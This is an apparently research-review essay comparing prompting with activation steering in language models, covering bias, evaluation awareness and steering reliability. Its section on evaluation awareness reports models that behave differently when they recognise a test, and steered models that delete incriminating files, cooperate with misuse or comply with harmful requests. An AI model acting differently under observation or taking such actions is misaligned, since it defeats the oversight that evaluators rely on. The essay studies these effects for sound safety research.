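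The results with names support this worry. When the implicit prompts used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the aligned 70B model gave biased responses only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Changing the text therefore made race clear and eliminated the bias, so this isn't a case where steering succeeded and prompting failed.

The aligned 8B model used in the substitution experiment gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Fine-tuning the 8B model's early layers reduced bias on both explicit and implicit prompts, with the explicit figure falling to 11.5%.

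It is also unclear how general the effect of alignment training is. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), similar training of two small Llama models greatly reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias roughly unchanged. The same researchers tested six larger models by having each choose two names from a mixed list, one to go with a good word and one with a bad word. On race, the models made the stereotypical choice in 27% to 46% of trials, and every model had a lower rate on race than on any of the other five topics. If the list held five names from each group, random choices would be stereotypical 28% of the time, so some of these models showed little sign of racial bias. On gender and occupation, the rates were between 73% and 100%.

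### Is there one hidden attitude?

Karvonen and Marks found models that favoured Black applicants in hiring, and fixed this by removing race from the models' internal representations. Sun and colleagues reduced a different bias, in which models linked "black" with guilt and weapons, by adding race to those representations. Hidden hostility to Black people would explain the word associations, but not why models favoured Black applicants.

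Someone who believes the hostility is real could add a second process to the explanation, as Fazio did in his theory of human attitudes. Perhaps alignment training taught the models to compensate whenever they detect that race is involved. In hiring, they would detect it from the applicant's name and overcompensate. In the word associations, they would fail to detect it, and their responses would show the hostility. Removing race from the résumés would then stop the compensation, while adding race to the word associations would trigger it.

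A simpler account, which doesn't involve hostility, also fits both sets of results. The models may tend to favour Black people slightly when a prompt is clearly about people, and separately associate the colour black with bad things, as much ordinary English does. The results with names fit this account well, since with names the aligned 70B model leaned in the same direction as the models in the hiring experiment.

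The main evidence against the simpler account comes from Bai and colleagues, who found that models still linked African names with unpleasant words, though less strongly than they linked the word "black". Colour words also don't easily explain GPT-4's preference for white executives. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Gao and colleagues found that the direction of hiring bias changed around then. The tasks also differed. Karvonen and Marks had models judge one candidate at a time, while Bai and colleagues had them compare two, because psychologists have found that comparisons are better at revealing implicit bias in people. Running both kinds of task on the same current models would help separate the two explanations.

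A more direct test would be to apply Karvonen and Marks's edit to Sun and colleagues' implicit prompts. Removing race from the activations should weaken the link between "black" and "revolver" if a hidden racial attitude causes it, but should make little difference if the model is responding to "black" as a colour.

### Do word-association tests measure anything implicit?

The human IAT measures how quickly people respond, while a word-association prompt records only which answers a model chooses. The prompt version has no time pressure and shows the whole list from the start, so a person taking it could easily guess its purpose and decide how to respond.

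In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' test to people. Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. Forty Dutch speakers read six Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents. For each word, they chose between a name typical of someone with a migration background and one typical of someone without.

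Each person did the task four times. The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 attempts the person matched every word with the stereotypical name. Oldenhof and colleagues think people noticed the two categories and applied a simple rule to the whole list. They conclude that in this design the test is mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. If the test measured explicit attitudes well, people's scores should have correlated with their explicit ratings of the two varieties, but Oldenhof and colleagues found no significant correlation. So many people had perfect or nearly perfect scores that there may have been too little variation to find one. Straattaal also developed partly among migrants and their children, so a person or a language model could give the stereotypical answers from general knowledge without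 being prejudiced.

The researchers also found that indirect and direct measures agreed more closely in models than in people. In a separate group of 83 people, IAT scores correlated at only 0.19 with the participants' ratings of how strongly they associated each variety with a migration background. In seven language models, word-association scores correlated at 0.58 with the same kind of ratings. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both measures draw on the same learned associations in models, which would be evidence against models having a separate implicit attitude.

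The two correlations aren't quite comparable. The human one reflects differences between individuals, while the model one also reflects differences in instructions, since the researchers sometimes told the models to answer as someone who did or did not speak Straattaal. An instruction that shifts both measures will make them correlate. The test format also made a correlation more likely for the models, because both of their tests recorded considered answers and neither measured speed.

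Forced choices can also exaggerate a weak association. Sun and colleagues had the models always produce the most probable answer. If a model gives "black" a 55% chance of going with "revolver" in every prompt, it will choose that pairing every time and appear 100% biased. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% could therefore mean that alignment training made the model's preferences more consistent rather than stronger. Reporting the probabilities behind each choice would settle this.

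### What reasoning changes

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If word-association tests detect something automatic that a model can override by deliberating, then reasoning should reduce the bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 of Bai and colleagues' stereotypes:

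| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in a single model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. Gemini and Llama hardly changed, so deliberation alone isn't enough.

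Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are fairly neutral, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace. Models without reasoning linked words like "cause" with unpleasant things and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets some models apply social values they learned in training, which discourage racial stereotypes but don't apply to words like "cause". If reasoning simply replaced automatic associations with considered judgements, it should have weakened these links too.

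This resembles Fazio's MODE model, in which people override an automatic evaluation only if they have both the motivation and the opportunity. Reasoning provides the opportunity, and training may provide something like the motivation. Reasoning helped least on skin tone, where the prompts used words such as "dark" and "light". These words have common meanings unrelated to people, so, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the models may not have treated the task as being about race.

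Even a short question may prompt this kind of correction. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed one of Bai and colleagues' word lists. When it was then asked the question in the paper's title, it immediately pointed out the bias in its own answer. One conversation is weak evidence, but a bias that a model identifies when asked to reconsider is not hidden in any strong sense.

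Reasoning is less dependable in hiring. It closed the racial gap in the commercial models Karvonen and Marks tested, but only until they added the top-10% rule, and Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. One possible reason is that the hiring gaps favor Black applicants. Training a model not to disparage Black people might lead it to correct itself when it pairs "black" with "guilty", but not when it accepts a well-qualified Black applicant. The mistake is visible only when that decision is compared with the one for a white applicant with the same résumé, which the model makes in a separate conversation.

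## Why might steering change a model's belief that it is being tested when telling it does not?

The hiring models responded to names that their instructions told them to ignore. In a safety test, evaluators would most like the model to ignore the fact that it is being tested. They want to predict how the model will act with real users, and a model that recognizes tests and behaves better in them will look safer than it is.

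Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked about an interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%, so anyone who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

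Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. As *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. Either way, evaluators need to make the model act as it would in deployment (ordinary use). They could tell it that it is deployed, or they could steer it.

### A model trained to recognize tests

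With an ordinary model, nobody can check whether steering has produced the behaviour the model would show in deployment. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* by training a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew in advance how it would behave in deployment.

The chosen behaviour was writing type hints, optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a function takes and returns. With hints, `area(width)` might become `area(width: float) -> float`. Type hints are harmless and easy to count.

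The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from documents about itself. According to these documents, it used type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, and it knew that a connection with Wood Labs, a fictional company that evaluates AI models, always meant it was being tested. In the second stage, called expert iteration, researchers repeatedly collected the model's answers, kept those that used type hints in evaluation settings, and trained the model on them. Afterwards, the model wrote more type hints in tests than in deployment.

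Hua and colleagues built their steering vector from the original model, before either training stage. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the same method on six models. The method uses 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The vector is the mean last-token activation for the deployment prompts minus the mean for the evaluation prompts.

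Steering with this vector made the trained model act as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present, but a user message such as "You're deployed now" did not.

Steering succeeded here where prompting failed, but prompting failed partly because the researchers had trained the model to keep up its test behaviour when the system prompt contained the cue and the user claimed that the model was deployed. They reasoned that a very capable model would not believe such a simple claim. That may well be true of some future model, but the experiment was built on that assumption, so its results can't support it.

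At least one statement still worked despite the training. In a later test, which Hua replicated with similar results, the user's message included the line "INFO: Not evaluation". The model had added type hints in 82% of the places where it could when given the cue alone, but it did so in only 29% with the extra line, close to the 26% without any cue.

So the experiment reveals very little about how often prompts fail in models without this training. It is better evidence about steering. The link between tests and type hints was invented, and the original model had never learned it, so the vector could hardly have contained it. The likeliest explanation is that steering changed how the model represented its situation, and the trained link did the rest. (The original model might already have written more casual code for real users, but steering that model would reveal this.)

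The vector's origin also matters, because evaluators might not trust a vector built from a model that has already learned to treat tests differently. Heidari and colleagues compared the vector's direction at several stages of training in two Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes the intermediate versions. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later versions was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Among the later versions, it was at least 0.998. A vector built early should therefore still point in roughly the right direction after ordinary training, though training aimed at hiding test awareness could change the direction more.

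### Evidence and estimates

There is an ordinary explanation for why steering might work when a statement doesn't. Suppose a waiter suspects that a customer is a restaurant critic. The customer can deny it, but a critic would deny it too, so the waiter has little reason to change his mind. A couple of drinks might make him less suspicious without giving him any reason at all. A prompt is like the denial, because the model can weigh it against everything else in the text. A steering vector is more like the drinks: it changes the estimate directly. (Bigelow and colleagues have developed a formal model of evidence and prior belief along these lines.)

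This explanation fits the model that Hua and colleagues trained. If a cue always means a test, a user who says otherwise must be wrong. It may also explain the "INFO" line, which looks like a notice from the software rather than a claim by the user. A simpler possibility is that the training examples included only conversational claims, so the model never learned to resist anything else.

Donnelly and colleagues provide a better test, because they did not train their model to distrust such statements. They also steered with a vector made from the same 16 pairs of prompts. Here is how often their model produced the § symbol, its sign that it had recognized a test, on four more sets of prompts:

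| Prompts | Unaltered | Told it is a test | Steered toward "test" | Told it is not a test | Steered toward "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

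A plain denial in the system prompt worked better than steering on all four sets, and far better on TruthfulQA. The model accepted the denial even when the questions looked exactly like a test.

That doesn't refute the ordinary explanation, since a trusting reader also treats statements as evidence. The weak effect of the "deployment" wording supports this explanation, since that sentence came from the same trusted source but didn't rule out a test. Still, we can predict very little from it unless we know how much a model trusts the person writing the prompt. The model may also have treated "this is not an evaluation" as an instruction to leave out the symbol, in which case its beliefs had little effect on whether it wrote the symbol.

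### Removing the clues

Evaluators can also change a prompt without making any claim about testing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports a survey of open models in scenarios that give an AI agent a chance to misbehave. Removing metacognitive instructions (those about the model's own thinking) from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models.

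So a change of prompt can succeed completely without including a statement that the model might disbelieve. It can remove instructions instead of asking the model to ignore them. Perhaps the instructions were a clue that the scenario was a test. Or perhaps they led the model to assess what kind of situation it was in, and it didn't do so without them. The second possibility doesn't fit the waiter analogy well, because the waiter is already suspicious.

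*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) compared steering with removing clues that a prompt is a test, using six small models. An automated editor rewrote 200 prompts that the models classified as tests to remove features typical of tests, such as multiple-choice formats. On average, editing changed the model's answer from "evaluation" to "deployment" for 48.2% of prompts, steering for 27.0%, and both together for 70.5%.

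If the two methods had worked on the same prompts, combining them would have changed about 48% of the answers. If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect about 62%. The actual figure was higher than both, so each method evidently helped with prompts that the other could not change alone. But Singh and Chaudhary measured self-reports by asking the models to classify each prompt, so the models' behaviour in a test might not have changed as well.

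### Has steering found the belief?

The idea that a vector changes the model's estimate suggests that researchers have located the estimate. The evidence for that is surprisingly poor.

Heidari and colleagues found that their direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, at least at the best layer. They gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, and a second model scored each response from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. Prompts with more test-like activations were barely more likely to produce such signs. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than with random directions. One reason may be that at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, which left little variation to predict.

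Yet steering toward "evaluation" along the same direction did change what the models wrote, raising the average score by up to about 0.7 points in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger. Donnelly and colleagues found a similar mismatch. On three of four sets of prompts, the vector's direction predicted the § symbol no better than guessing, although steering along it changed how often the symbol appeared.

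A direction can therefore affect whether a model recognizes a test without being where the model represents that recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual direction into two parts, one for recognizing the situation and one for choosing how to act. Steering along a recognition direction made a specially trained model act more as it did in tests, but its remarks about testing did not increase proportionally. An evaluator who steers along the combined direction may be changing the model's recognition of the test, its choice of action, or both. The evaluation gives a fair picture of how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test only if steering changes recognition without directly changing the choice of action.

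### What developers have found

The most detailed results from a commercial model are in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a report released with the model. One of its tests used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence while nobody was recording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in these scenarios, but it remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time.

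Anthropic then steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time. Four came from pairs of opposite prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The other ten were features, which are directions that an automated method found and researchers labelled, for example as "fake or suspicious content". Steering away from any of the 14 made the model remark less often on being tested. In some cases it also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but the steered model deleted them.

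Steering with ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the increase wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model. This comparison is weaker for the four vectors made from prompts, because Anthropic matched the size of the random features only to that of the other features. Steering may also have impaired the model's judgement in a more specific way. When the model deleted the files, it didn't reason about the decision at all, which Anthropic found unusual.

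The effect also depended on the test. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed on the first test without steering. These results suggest that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests but mostly on other factors.

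In April 2026, Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three vectors and compared them with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Steering against awareness of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly. One of the three vectors contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't, so it may have changed behaviour without changing any belief about testing.

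Suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested increased deception more than it did in recent earlier models, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. In June 2026, however, Anthropic described the behavioural effects of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as modest.

A model that recognizes a test does not always behave well in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results from a tool that translates activations into text. Researchers applied the tool mostly to transcripts that their monitoring had flagged from an early version of the model. In some transcripts, the model seemed to recognize a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others, it seemed to recognize that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but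 complied anyway.

By November 2026, Anthropic's automated scoring found that evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains that the new card gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because the 43% could include many choices that made the model look better and many that made it look worse.

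These steering experiments compared steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't show whether telling the model in a sentence would have worked as well. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 may have doubted the line, or believed it and cheated anyway. Fable 5.2 apparently believed it, but a tester has little reason to claim falsely that a task is a test. Evaluators need to know whether the same model would believe a tester who denied that it was being tested, which is a harder question.

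## Where does prompting succeed and steering fail?

In the broadest comparisons, prompting has usually done better than steering, largely because it damages the text less. The exceptions include hiring decisions and some safety tests, where internal edits worked and instructions failed.

### Five hundred concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning (further training) on 500 concepts. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A second model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

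score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a steered model can't score well by talking about bridges and ignoring the question.

Wu and colleagues tested two small Gemma-2 models from Google. They had a language model write a prompt for each concept, and they built the steering vectors from 144 example texts per concept, choosing the best of 14 strengths. These are the average scores:

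| Method | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three versions) | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds features, such as the one behind Golden Gate Claude.

Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, came close to prompting, and only on the smaller model, where it scored 0.633 at one layer, compared with 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, ReFT-r1 never exceeded 0.630, while prompting rose to about 1.07.

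Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. This training affects what we can infer from the scores about the model's dispositions, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a method. They also think the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders. They relabelled the features by matching them with user tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The features then did about as well as LoRA, the weakest of the fine-tuning methods, but still worse than prompting.

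### How far the gap has closed

In July 2025, Zhengxuan Wu wrote in *On representation steering* that newer steering methods had narrowed the gap with prompting but still performed worse. He thought steering was more promising for suppressing a behaviour, because it can resist jailbreaks that defeat a prompt.

In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte beat prompting on this benchmark with a method that trains edits at every layer to imitate a prompt's effect on activations. The method scored 0.871 to prompting's 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model, and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant.

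*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is mainly about side effects like this. It compares 23 methods on the same two models, using 15 measures that include general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation-steering method, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. When the instructions were in other languages, steering usually kept its intended effect, but the answers lost more relevance and fluency than they did in English.

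Steering is also weak at formatting. The larger Gemma model followed instructions such as writing in a given number of sections 85.7% of the time when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. This is partly because one vector for "several sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out instructions that need a number or other detail, their best steering method beat prompting on three of four models. Combining prompting and steering raised the larger Gemma model's compliance to 93.1%.

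These models are small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters. Since prompting improved so much on the larger Gemma model, it would be surprising if it lost its advantage on the most capable models, but outsiders can't steer those models to check.

### Traits and famous people

Bas and Novak looked for a pattern in which behaviours steering can produce. GPT-4.1 judged how strongly each answer from Llama 3.1 8B showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100:

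| Behaviours | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

On one account, steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. For example, a Marie Curie vector might change the model's style, but it wouldn't make the model recall that she discovered radium.

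The trait scores are weaker evidence for steering than they appear. Steering leads by only two or three points, and its text was much worse. Out of 100, steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted text averaged about 88 and 80. A judge can easily find neuroticism or hallucination in a rambling answer, but an imitation of Marie Curie has to be coherent to be convincing. The lower quality could therefore reduce the scores for public figures while leaving the trait scores unchanged or even raising them. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may have rewarded caricature.

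Heyman and Vandeputte steered a Llama model to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, and set the strength so that steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The ordinary difference-in-means vector then scored 30.2 on average, compared with 95.7 for prompting. Their own steering method scored 96.4, so steering can produce these traits in coherent text.

A more recent study does support Bas and Novak's pattern. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, developed a way to filter out parts of a steering vector that are unrelated to the target. For personality and emotion, they counted only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85%. These are the results for the larger Gemma-2 model:

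| Target | No steering | Prompting | Difference in means | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Personality (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| Truthful, informative answers (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

The filtered vector also beat prompting on personality, emotion and truthfulness in the other two models, and lost to it on the AxBench concepts. But Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering separately for each target, while the prompt was a short instruction such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." That wording suits a topic better than a personality trait. They also had 23 people rate some of the answers, and these raters agreed with the automatic judge about which steering methods were best. But the raters saw no prompted answers, so their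 ratings don't confirm that steering beats prompting on traits.

Even if the pattern is real, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain it. An internal edit was enough to make Golden Gate Claude mention that drivers pay a toll on the bridge, a fact stored in the model. Steering did badly on persona archetypes and capital letters, even though talking like a pirate takes very little knowledge and writing in capital letters takes none.

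Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They built vectors for 16 relations between words, such as "give the antonym". With the right vector, a model given only a word often answered with its antonym. The vector got the model to use knowledge it already had, and didn't contain the antonyms itself.

I think a better explanation is that the usual steering vector, which adds the same push at every word, suits qualities that run through a whole text. Cheerfulness can affect every sentence in much the same way, but an impression of Marie Curie has to mention radium in one sentence and Paris in another, so a constant push is badly suited to it. Bas and Novak could test the two explanations by having the judge score Curie's manner and the facts of her life separately.

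### Vectors that push the wrong way

Steering can also work on average but fail on individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

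For example, suppose a researcher has three pairs of texts, each with one text that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and the differences between their activations are (4, 1), (3, −1) and (−4, 3). The steering vector is the average, (1, 1). It points broadly the same way as the first two differences but slightly against the third (the dot product is 1 × −4 + 1 × 3 = −1), so adding it would push texts like those in the third pair away from the trait.

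Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors work better when the individual activation differences point in similar directions. They conclude that steering is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour. But their measure counts even a tiny push the wrong way as a failure, and they didn't test how often a prompt would have backfired on the same questions.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well. The paper suggests that they are different linear approximations of the same nonlinear behaviour. If so, a low cosine similarity between a prompt's effect on activations and a steering vector is poor evidence that the two act on different dispositions.

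### Stronger steering, worse text

Steering harder can strengthen a weak effect. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian tried this in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) with 13 models summarizing conversations, news and scientific articles. In the smallest Llama model, a prompt for optimism raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2.

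At steering strengths above 2, the summaries got much worse. The models first made up facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. Prompting was weaker than steering in small models but about equal in large ones, which is another sign that prompting benefits more from scale.

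The best compromise was to use a prompt and a steering vector together, both at moderate strength. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector at a strength of 0.5 combined with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as the vector alone did at 1.5. A prompt can apparently produce part of the change without pushing the activations as far from their normal range as a stronger vector would.

### Where the vector comes from

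A steering vector can also fail because researchers took it from the wrong text, or from the wrong place in the right text. Ye and colleagues varied only the source of the activations while steering toward behaviors such as mentioning dogs or coffee, using lots of emoji and refusing requests.

Many researchers make steering vectors by averaging activations over answers that already show the behaviour. In this experiment, those vectors succeeded only 20% of the time, while vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model began to answer, succeeded 48% of the time. Ye and colleagues think steering works best with activations from when the model is about to do something, rather than after it has done so.

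Ye and colleagues got better results by removing what the prompt had in common with ordinary text. For example, one prompt asked for sentences about dogs and ended with an unfinished answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They subtracted the activations for the unfinished answer alone from those for the whole prompt. This raised success on Gemma-2 9B to 86%, compared with 60% when they subtracted ordinary negative examples. These figures are somewhat high because they are the best results from many layers and strengths, but the researchers reported the best result for every source of steering vectors.

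Steering can also fail when most of the source texts share a topic. When Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of their examples from a single topic, the score of a simple steering vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the direction for that topic was 0.85, so it mostly represented the topic instead of what it was meant to capture. Their filter brought the score back to 0.543 without using any information about the topics.

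### What can we learn from a failed vector?

A steering vector's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a disposition. The researcher may even have found the right direction. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each direction could detect its concept. Given one text with the concept and one without, the difference-in-means direction picked out the right one about 94% of the time, slightly better than prompting a model to judge. The activations therefore contained information about the concept, yet adding the direction to them did little to make the model write about it.

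In Llama 3.2 3B, neither a prompt nor moderate steering alone made summaries much more toxic, but combining them did, without completely ruining the summaries' quality. Someone who tested each method only separately might have concluded that the model couldn't write a readable toxic summary.

Repeated failure is more informative. If vectors from several well-chosen sources all fail at many layers and strengths, but a prompt works, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on a single direction that researchers could have found this way. That would be a problem for the inner-state view of dispositions but not for the trait view, because the prompted model still shows the pattern of behaviour. Llama can plainly imitate Marie Curie when prompted, whether or not adding a vector has the same effect. But the prompt's success only shows that the model has an ability, which it may have no tendency to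 use without being asked.

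## Can prompting and steering be described as changes to one belief?

Bigelow and colleagues have a precise theory of how prompting and steering could act on the same thing in a model even when only one of them changes its behaviour. They propose that a language model has a degree of belief in a concept, such as answering the way a psychopath would, and that this belief determines how likely the model is to give matching answers. In their theory, examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes the prior, which is how strongly the model believes in the concept before it sees any evidence.

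"Belief" here means little more than a probability that predicts the model's behavior. The theory is still a strong claim because it includes a formula for how prompting and steering combine.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a model gives the psychopathic answer 20% of the time. Its odds of doing so are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is when the concept is present than when it is absent. If the evidence is eight times more likely, the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

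Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so:

log odds after the evidence = log prior odds + log of how much better the evidence fits

Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log odds of 2 to 88%, and log odds of −2 to 12%. In general, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds)), where e is about 2.718. Plotted against log odds, probability forms an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

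Earlier research found that models gain less from each additional example in a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that N examples of the psychopathic answer provide evidence in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. If each example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. With α = 0.5, it grows with the square root of N, so a prompt needs four times as many examples to provide twice as much evidence.

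For steering, they assume that the model represents the concept along a straight direction in activation space, and that the log odds rise steadily with the activation's position along it. Steering with strength m then adds a fixed amount, a × m, whatever the prompt contains. This is why they treat it as a change to the prior. The full formula is:

log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's log odds with no steering and no examples. The constant a describes how strongly the model responds to the vector, and the constant γ (gamma) describes how strongly it responds to examples.

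### How one method can fail

Take an invented model with a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the matching answer becomes the likelier one when 0.5 × √N reaches 4, which takes 64 examples. Steering with a strength of 2 leaves only 2 to make up, so 16 examples are enough. Steering against the trait with a strength of −1 raises the number to 100. These are the probabilities of a matching answer:

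| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a researcher tried a prompt with 16 examples and got the trait 12% of the time. If she then tried a steering strength of 6 without any examples, the log odds would be 2 and she would get the trait 88% of the time. Both methods would have acted on the same belief, and steering would only have changed it more, but she might conclude that steering had reached something that prompting couldn't. If she had instead compared a steering strength of 2 with a prompt of 144 examples, prompting would have seemed more effective.

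The formula also explains why two methods that fail separately can work together. In the table, 16 examples alone and a steering strength of 2 alone each give 12%, but the combination gives 50%. Llama 3.2 3B's toxic summaries followed this pattern.

Percentages can also make steering look more erratic than it is. In the experiment with the § symbol, steering cut the symbol's frequency from 18.9% to 0.1% on the safety questions but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the exam questions. These are drops of about 5.5 and 3.5 in log odds. Steering had a weaker effect on the exam questions, but even a drop of 5.5 would have left the symbol on roughly 60% of them, because the model's initial belief that they were a test was so strong. The comparison is only approximate, since it uses averages over many questions rather than the log odds for each one.

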